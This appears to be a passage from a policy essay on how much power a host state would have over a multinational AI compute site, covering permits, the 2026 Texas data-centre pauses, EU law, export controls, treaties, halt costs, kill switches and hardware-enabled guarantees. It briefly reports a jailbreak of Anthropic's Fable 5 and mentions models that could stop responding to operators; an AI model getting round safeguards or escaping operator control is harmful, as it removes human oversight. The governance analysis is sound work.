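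Other countries can use a site without hosting it. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*, an expert at the Polish data centre association said that Lithuania, Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia had declared that they were ready to use a site in Poland. If the Polish authorities then stopped the site from operating, those countries could presumably only bring claims under their contracts. A consortium may reduce this dependence by splitting the site between several member states. At least one location must have 75,000 chips or more, so the host of the main location would still have the most leverage.

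### Proposals for a joint international AI project

Proposals for a worldwide project have less legal detail. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a publicly funded laboratory where several countries pool researchers and computers. Taken literally, the comparison implies that the host state would have as little power over the laboratory as France and Switzerland have over CERN, but the label alone does not settle whether it would.

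In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal describes a highly secure, safety-focused body but does not cover the legislation needed to enforce the ban. The host's position would matter more in this design than in any other, because if the consortium worked at a single site, a host that closed it would stop all lawful development of advanced AI, and the other members could not turn to a competitor.

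In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested a different model: Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to build a satellite communications system. Its headquarters were in Washington, and an American company, Comsat, initially held a majority of the investment and managed the system. As both the host and the strongest member, the United States did not need permits or inspections to influence Intelsat. The host of an AI project on this model would probably have much more control than France has over ITER, mostly through shares and votes.

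### What the host could use to stop work

The table assumes that the host is an EU member state and that no special treaty limits its powers.

| Lever | Who decides | Legal ground | Speed | Operator's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and environmental permits | Local, regional or national authorities | Planning and environmental law | Often years to obtain; a refusal stops work that has not begun | Administrative appeal, then the courts |
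| Grid connection | The grid operator, under an energy regulator | Energy law and the connection contract | Immediate for a site awaiting connection | Complaint to the regulator, then the courts |
| AI law | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Act | Probably months, after requests for information and an evaluation | The Court of Justice of the European Union |
| Export controls | National licensing authorities | EU rules on goods with civilian and military uses | Work that needs a licence has to wait for it | Appeal under national law |
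| Cybersecurity | National cybersecurity authorities | National laws implementing the EU's NIS2 directive | Usually after warnings and a deadline | National courts |
| Requisition or seizure | The government, or judicial authorities in a criminal case | Emergency, defence or criminal law | Possibly hours or days | National courts, usually afterwards, and compensation for requisition |

A planning authority or energy regulator has to justify its use of these powers with reasons connected to its own task, and a court can check them. A government can weigh foreign policy, public opinion and security together, and it often has faster procedures. At ITER, the regulator's independence protects the other members from an order to stop work for political reasons, but a compute site would have no such protection where the decision belonged to the executive.

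### Building and environmental permits

A host state can delay a site considerably without refusing any approval. The Polish data centre association found that a data centre project takes about 49 months on average, including about 25 spent waiting for decisions, appeals and consents from some 20 public bodies. It wants a special procedure that would take at most 12 months. The association represents the industry, so it has an interest in describing the process as slow, but its figures show that a host's influence would be greatest during the approval stage.

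A consortium must start operating its gigafactory within 18 months of signing the contract. If permits took as long as they do on average in Poland, a consortium that applied only after signing would still be waiting for them at the deadline. Bidders therefore need most permits, or a site that already has them, before they know whether they have won. The second phase of a medium-sized site triples the number of chips within 12 months of funding becoming available. If that expansion needs new buildings or generators, the host's authorities could again refuse or delay it.

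Permitting gives the host state less power over the site once the buildings are finished and the permits are final. An environmental authority could still act if the site broke its conditions on noise, water or emissions, but it could not lawfully use a water permit to object to an AI model.

### The Texas pauses of 2026

Texas provides the clearest recent example of a government stopping data centres. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's grid. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the order went to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator. ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres. Together they asked for over 474 gigawatts, about five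 times the grid's record demand.

ERCOT reacted the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power. The threshold would have covered gigafactories at full size, which need at least 120 or 150 megawatts, but probably not in their first phase, when EuroHPC JU expects them to need 15 to 50.

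Accounts differ on who imposed the pause. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that the governor told the regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving connections until the audit was done. National Law Review describes an order to carry out an audit and reports that ERCOT responded by pausing its work. ERCOT may have made the formal decision, but the governor clearly initiated the pause, and ERCOT complied in less than a day.

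Abbott extended the halt on 21 September, when he wrote to the state's environmental commission and told it to stop processing data centre permits until ERCOT had finished its audit. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the letter also covered approvals by other state agencies and set no end date. Abbott cited grid reliability, household electricity bills and local water supplies. He acted first through directives to agencies, and planned to ask the legislature to put the protections into law afterwards.

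The environmental commission resumed issuing permits by 16 November, eight weeks after the letter. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The commission said that ERCOT had completed its audit, but National Law Review found that ERCOT had finished only the part that gathered information on communities, with its full findings due on 10 December. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that the grid pause had ended. A company could therefore have a permit to build a data centre without knowing when it could start operating.

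The pause affected only projects waiting for approval, not data centres already in operation. In this it worked like a hold point at ITER, but it had no published criteria that a company could meet to have it lifted. Its effect on serious projects is hard to measure because many of the paused projects may never have gone ahead anyway. The chair of the Public Utility Commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects from Batch Zero and gave 204, with a combined demand of 66.4 gigawatts, conditional places in the top tier.

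A new government could also change the policy. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election and takes office in January 2027, promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers adopted stricter rules. A multinational site in such a place would have to plan for elections in which citizens of its other member countries cannot vote.

A European government would find it harder to copy Texas, because EU electricity law requires national energy regulators to decide independently of ministers. The law also lets grid operators refuse access for lack of capacity if they give reasons. A parliament could still pass a moratorium, subject to EU law, and a real shortage of power would have the same effect. Texas is also considering a standard connection contract that would let its grid operator, ERCOT, reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances, which could give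 ERCOT some influence over a site after it opens.

### The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, not the host state, the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, and request measures to reduce serious risks. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

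These powers apply to AI models rather than to the hardware used to train them. A provider that sells a model in the EU has to comply wherever the model was trained, and a host state cannot use the rules to gain extra authority over a site. If the Commission restricted a model trained at a gigafactory in Spain, for example, the chips there could keep running other customers' work.

The Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, or AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A joint laboratory that trained a powerful model and shared it only among governments might therefore fall partly or wholly outside the Act, depending on how those governments used the model. The Commission would then lack the powers it has over a commercial provider, and the host state would have to rely on its national law.

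### Export controls, cybersecurity and requisition

Under EU export rules, national authorities license exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, including those sent electronically. If the host's authorities decided that a trained model was covered, they could delay its transfer to partners outside the EU, though training could continue. The delay would hurt those partners most, because members inside the EU can exchange most such items without a licence.

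The state whose companies supply the chips may have stronger export powers than the host. El Derecho reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactory consortia obtain equipment. The United States can require export licences for advanced chips and attach conditions to the licences, and a European host could not override a refusal. This power would matter most before delivery and whenever the equipment is replaced, since AI chips age quickly.

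An EU host state would have more direct powers under cybersecurity law. NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, covers data centre and cloud companies. If a company classed as essential ignores other enforcement measures, national authorities can temporarily suspend a certificate or authorisation for its services, or ask the responsible body to do so. They can also seek to have its chief executive temporarily barred from managerial duties. But suspending an authorisation only works if the operator needs one, and a data centre may not have one that covers its computing.

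Requisition is the most drastic power because it lets the host use the site as well as stop it. In France, the government can requisition property and services by decree when activities essential to the life of the nation are threatened. Such a decree could in principle put a compute site at the state's disposal within days, and the owners' main remedy would be compensation. The host would still need people who could run the site, and operators abroad might be able to lock the systems remotely. Judicial authorities investigating a crime could also seize servers, although they would more often copy the data. The ITER Headquarters Agreement rules out requisition, but a gigafactory owned by a commercial consortium would have no comparable protection unless a treaty provided it.

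### Whether any state licenses the operation of a compute site

No state is known to license the operation of a large compute site the way France licenses ITER. Some countries, including China, license commercial data centres as telecommunications services, and many regulate their generators, noise and water use. None of these regimes is known to require a regulator to examine the dangers of a large training run before it starts.

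The United States came closer to supervising compute sites themselves in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report the existence and location of large computing clusters to the government. The order did not require companies to seek permission to run a cluster, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The gigafactory tender contains something like a hold point. EuroHPC JU must accept a technical audit before a site formally starts operating under the contract, and again after the site expands. The audit checks whether the consortium has delivered what it promised, and triggers the public payments. A site that failed the audit would lose money, but the tender does not make passing it a legal condition for running the machine.

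A host state that wanted powers like those France has over ITER would therefore have to create them by statute or treaty. It would need a regulator able to judge AI risks and a list of steps that require approval, such as starting a training run above a certain size. ITER's hold points come before physical steps that inspectors can see, but an operator can start a training run with a few commands, so the regulator would also need reliable access to the site's logs and power records.

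### Data embassies and other treaties that limit the host

States can also agree to limit the host's powers. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on a "data embassy", a site in a Luxembourg state data centre where Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in case it loses access to the originals. The treaty makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition and seizure, much as diplomatic law does for an embassy. Estonia thus controls its data in Luxembourg without owning the land.

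Gulf states have passed or proposed similar arrangements to attract foreign customers. A 2018 Bahraini law provides that a foreign customer's data in a local data centre can remain subject to the law of the customer's country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three options: a data centre reserved for a foreign government, one that an operator runs under an agreement with a foreign government, and ordinary cloud services whose customers' data stay under foreign law. The first option is closest to the Estonian model and would depend on a treaty between the two governments.

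A multinational AI site could adopt the same protection, but it would need more than a data embassy does. Estonia's copies in Luxembourg are backups, so a week without power there would be an inconvenience, and Estonia could rebuild the store elsewhere. A site with 100,000 chips would continuously draw about as much electricity as a small city from the host's grid. If a treaty only made the premises inviolable, the host's police could not enter, but its grid operator could still disconnect the site. The treaty would therefore have to oblige the host to supply power, list the grounds on which it could interrupt the supply, and set up a quick way to settle disputes. The members would also have to decide whether to keep an exception for safety law, as ITER's members did. Without one, the host would have no authority over accidents and misuse on its own territory.

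## Whether the power to stop an AI compute site would amount to control

The French regulator can stop ITER but has no practical control over what it does, who uses it or on what terms. A host state that could stop a multinational AI compute site might come closer to such control. A delay would probably harm the other members more than a delay at ITER would, and a government might end a stoppage in exchange for concessions that a nuclear regulator could not lawfully demand.

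### The American order of June 2026

The best recent evidence of how a government uses such a power concerns two AI models rather than a site. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

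The government was reacting to Amazon researchers' discovery of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security weaknesses and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the authorities when it found malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and significant computing power. Anthropic describes these promises as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation, so the order may not have produced all of them.

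### Five points of comparison with ITER

| Question | ITER | Multinational AI compute site |
|---|---|---|
| Can the work move elsewhere? | No, there is only one such machine | Finished models can move quickly; large training runs can move only if enough chips are free |
| What does a delay cost? | Roughly €100 million a month on one estimate | Several times as much for a very large site, plus lost ground against rivals |
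| Does stopping give access to what is inside? | No | Not by itself, but a government could demand access as the price of lifting the order |
| Are the grounds technical and checkable? | Mostly | Yes for power, water and fire safety; much less so for dangerous computing |
| Is the regulator separate from the government? | Yes, by statute | It depends on which power the host uses |

ITER's experiments need one particular machine, but a training run can move to another site that has the software, data and enough chips. A finished model is even easier to move. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run, fill terabytes of storage and that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them.

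Chips are harder to replace. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that large data centres take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. It estimated that the most powerful site of 2026 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 9 per cent of the capacity that customers worldwide had received by late 2025. A project that lost a site of this size would have to rent chips from other companies, possibly including rivals.

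A stop order does not by itself give the host any chips or models. But unless a treaty kept them out, the host's police could enter the site and might be able to take the weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), security that could protect weights against the most capable states may take many years to develop. The American case suggests that a government could get access more easily by asking for it while the company is waiting for permission to resume.

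A stop at ITER also affects all seven members alike, whereas the American order applied only to foreigners. On 26 June the US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, before any foreign partner. A similar order at a multinational site could exclude most members' staff while the host's own researchers kept working. The host would then be deciding who uses the site, which is part of practical control. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had also affected British customers, and he raised the issue of technological sovereignty.

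The government's grounds were also harder to check than ASN's. When ASN refused to let ITER start assembly, it cited requirements it had published years earlier, and the organisation could compare its neutron forecast with the number in its licence. Anthropic says the AI industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that the government was worried about, though the company had an interest in this result. It now proposes to score jailbreaks on how much capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If a host government had to apply such a scale, it would be easier to hold it to its stated reasons.

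The French commissioners take no instructions from the government, whereas the US Commerce Secretary, who lifted the order, is a member of it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that an executive order of June 2026 divided the testing of new models among several national security bodies instead of giving the main role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier designated Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. If the designation was a response to that disagreement, the government used a security power in a dispute over terms of use. French law does not allow the nuclear regulator to use its powers in this way.

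### What a 12-month halt would cost

ASN took almost 12 months to examine ITER's assembly file. Suppose a host state halts an AI site for that long, and the site has 1 gigawatt of power for its servers. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of such a site at $44 billion, of which $30 billion pays for servers and other IT hardware. If the hardware is useful for five years, a one-year halt wastes a fifth of its useful life, worth $6 billion.

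This leaves out the buildings, the staff and the cost of capital. Epoch AI also estimates the full annual cost of owning and running such a site at about $8.5 billion. A halted site would save most of its electricity bill, which is about $0.6 billion a year on the model's assumptions. The loss would therefore be about $7.9 billion a year, or $660 million a month.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last, which is disputed. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites technical estimates of one to three years, while SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that chips last much longer than many claim. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate equipment depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, but the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated. The table uses Epoch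 AI's figures for three assumptions and subtracts the same electricity saving in each case.

| Useful life of the IT equipment | Annual cost of the site | Loss from a 12-month halt | Loss if a second site takes half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $12.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Epoch AI's standard assumption | $8.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $4 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

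These figures may be too high if chips mainly fail from heat and electrical stress, because switched-off chips would keep some of their working life. But even unused chips lose value when better ones appear. Princeton CITP notes that Nvidia's newer GB200 chip runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. The figures also measure the site's cost, not the value of its output, and members would be unlikely to build it unless they expected the output to be worth more.

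Falling behind its rivals could hurt a halted project more than the financial loss. A common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. Estimates published in 2026 by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. That is three doublings in twelve months, so rivals' systems would go from, say, 10-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks while the halted project made no progress.

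This factor of eight shows how quickly a leading project could fall behind, but it may be too high or too low. It assumes that the recent pace continues and that the project makes no progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the doubling time of seven months that held from 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of only 3.3. A project that restarted could also learn from its rivals' published work and catch up faster than they had advanced. A system that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as useful.

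In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of task length, so a worldwide chip shortage would slow the rivals and narrow the gap. However, the model assumes that AI systems cannot greatly speed up their own development through better software alone. If they could, a rival's lead might grow much faster than the factor of eight suggests.

### A second site in another state

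A second site that could take half the work would cut the financial loss to about $4 billion. But keeping half a gigawatt idle in reserve would cost about $4 billion every year, as much as it would save in a year-long halt. It would be cheaper to split the project between two sites and use both, or to have an agreement that the project's work displaces less urgent work elsewhere.

If half the work produced half the progress, the length of the tasks the project's systems could do would double one and a half times in the year, to about 2.8 times what it was. The systems would then be behind the rivals' by another factor of 2.8, or six months.

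Data from Whitfill and colleagues suggest a slightly smaller gap. At OpenAI, computing power and the length of tasks its models could handle grew at almost the same rate. If this relationship holds, a project with half its planned computing power would eventually handle tasks half as long, which at the recent pace would put it four months behind. A second site would thus reduce a one-year setback to four to six months, which a project with a comfortable lead could survive.

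### How a veto becomes control

The argument that a veto amounts to control depends on what the other members would give up to end a halt. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting groups of states disable much of each other's AI computing. They do not expect states to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to give lagging states leverage to make leading states slow down or share their technology.

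A host could use the same leverage to get more of the site for itself. Suppose it offered to end a halt in return for an extra tenth of the site's computing time for five years. At $8.5 billion a year, this would cost the members about $4.25 billion, about as much as a halt of six and a half months. If they expected the halt to last longer, they would save money by accepting, even without counting the harm of falling behind rivals. They might accept within weeks if the race with those rivals were close.

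The host's threat to stop the site is most credible if the host has strong AI companies of its own. A halt would then do less harm to the host than to its partners, and the host might even welcome one that held back a competitor. The host could also refuse every offer and wait for the partners' best researchers to leave for its own companies.

### Why a veto may only be a brake

In other circumstances a halt would hurt the host as much as anyone, because the host would lose the use of its own share of the chips and foreign investors would be less likely to build there again. A host that depended on the site to compete in AI could not keep it shut for long. A stop order also does not compel anyone to work, so the host could not use the idle chips to train a model of its choice unless it seized the site and found people to run it.

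The American case gives this view some support. The order ended after 18 days, and according to The Next Web, several outlets attributed this partly to industry criticism and to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground, although the government did not give this explanation. If they were right, competitive pressure affected the government as well as the company. But the company accepted conditions, so even a short stop gave the government some bargaining power.

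Which argument holds depends mainly on whether the host or its partners would be hurt less by a delay. A veto would come close to control if the host had its own AI industry, its partners had no other site, and the government could choose its terms for lifting the order. It would be closer to a power to delay if the host needed the project as much as its partners did and had to let the site restart once they had fixed a stated problem. The veto would also be weaker if an international agreement slowed the partners' rivals too, because a shutdown would then lose the partners money without putting them far behind.

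The United States would be in the strongest position to turn a veto into control, because it has leading AI companies. Forethought's tentative sketch, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nevertheless puts half of the project's data centres there, partly to make the project more attractive to the United States and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in other likely founding countries. Two of its safeguards guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

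### Limiting the host's power by treaty

Members could let the host stop the site only for safety reasons, the same limit that French law places on the regulator at ITER. The treaty would list the dangers that justify a stop, such as fire, theft of model weights, or a model that could help people build weapons. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is set out in law, transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. But such a list would miss dangers that nobody had foreseen, and a host that learned of a threat from a secret source might have to choose between revealing the source and letting the work continue. A general exception for serious and imminent risks would solve both problems, but would give a host with other motives an easy excuse to stop the site.

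Notice requirements and deadlines would reduce the cost of a mistaken or dishonest stop. An AI treaty could let the host act without notice in an emergency, as France may at ITER, but make each order lapse after 14 days unless the host published its reasons. A two-week halt of the 1-gigawatt site would cost about $300 million, compared with $7.9 billion for a year-long halt.

Some dangers would take longer than two weeks to assess, however, and the operator might resume dangerous work because the examiners had run out of time. Treating silence as permission, as ITER's licence does for the first hydrogen plasma, would be riskier still, because an operator could then benefit from submitting a confusing file.

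Arbitration would let someone outside the host's government judge whether a stop was justified. For arbitration to work quickly enough, the treaty would have to name the tribunal, its technical experts and a deadline in advance, which the ITER Headquarters Agreement does not do. The members would also have to decide whether the site stays closed during the case. Keeping it closed for a three-month case would cost them about $2 billion, but leaving it open could let the operator finish a dangerous training run before the ruling. As a compromise, the site could keep running models that the regulator had already examined but not train new ones.

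The tribunal could also order the host to pay for an unjustified stop. This would deter a government from using safety as a pretext, but it would also deter an honest regulator from ordering a stop in doubtful cases, since an error could cost its country billions. Arbitrators might have to see details of a dangerous technique, and each person who saw those details would make a leak more likely.

### Reserve sites and copies of models

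A reserve site in a second country would give the host's veto less leverage without removing it. It would also let the operator escape a justified stop by moving dangerous work to a more lenient country. The treaty could require the second state to review any work that the first had stopped because of the computing itself, and let work interrupted by a power shortage or a permit dispute move freely. Even then, the second regulator might be under pressure to approve work that the members had just paid to move. Because a large site takes at least a year to build, the members would need the reserve before any dispute began.

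Copies of finished models would protect members against losing what they had already paid for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a jointly owned computing cluster and suggests that, with good enough security, the project could transfer model weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. The host could then stop future training but could not cut other members off from existing models, as long as they had enough chips to run them.

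Copying the model may be the most dangerous remedy, because nobody can reliably recall the copies. If the members later found that the model could help terrorists or that they could not control it, they would have to rely on every holder to delete it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in a few physical locations, since this may be the only practical way to monitor how people use a model. Each additional copy makes monitoring harder and gives thieves another target.

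Forethought's essay suggests a safer version. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founding members it lists, that means six, so the host could not take the model for itself and any four members could block its use. However, a member that the host had shut out would need five others to agree before it could use the model.

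The essay would also give the leaders of all founding members access to "kill switches" for the data centres. Unlike the other remedies, this would make it easier to stop a dangerous run, because the members would not have to rely on the host. But it would not help them keep a site open against the host's wishes. Depending on how many leaders had to agree to a halt, it could also give each of them the host's power to bargain by threatening one.

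### Chips that need several members' approval

Members could also build the rules into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra processor beside each AI chip that would check what the chip does and enforce agreed rules. Under the specification in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance authorised the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cautions that such devices do not yet exist and that nobody knows when they will be ready.

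The effect would depend on how many approvals the chips needed. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that run only with a digitally signed licence from a government. If the chips needed a licence from every member, any member could shut down the site. If a licence from any one member were enough, the host could no longer disable the chips alone, because all the members would have to refuse. But a single reckless member could then keep a dangerous system running when all the others wanted to stop it. Requiring, say, three licences out of five would be a compromise, since any three members could disable the chips but two could not.

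If every member had to approve each rule change, no member could rewrite the rules in its own favour, but new safety rules would come slowly, and the member most willing to take risks would in effect set the limit for everyone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules should expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and that a majority could extend them if the members failed to agree on new ones. This would prevent one member from shutting the chips down by refusing to sign new rules, but it could keep outdated rules in force.

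The members would also have to trust the extra processor. A country that designed it could hide a way to disable the chips and so secretly regain the veto. Aarne and Petrie propose using two processors, each from a different bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. As an example, they suggest that two sets of security measures might add 10 per cent to the chip's cost, compared with 5 per cent for one. For a 1-gigawatt site with $30 billion of IT hardware, the second set would cost at most about $1.5 billion. It would prevent either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but either could still stop the chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

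Even a perfect version of these chips would limit only the host's power over the computing. The host could still cut off the electricity unless the treaty guaranteed the supply. Such a guarantee would make the site less safe, because cutting the electricity is the simplest way to stop a system that no longer responds to its operators.
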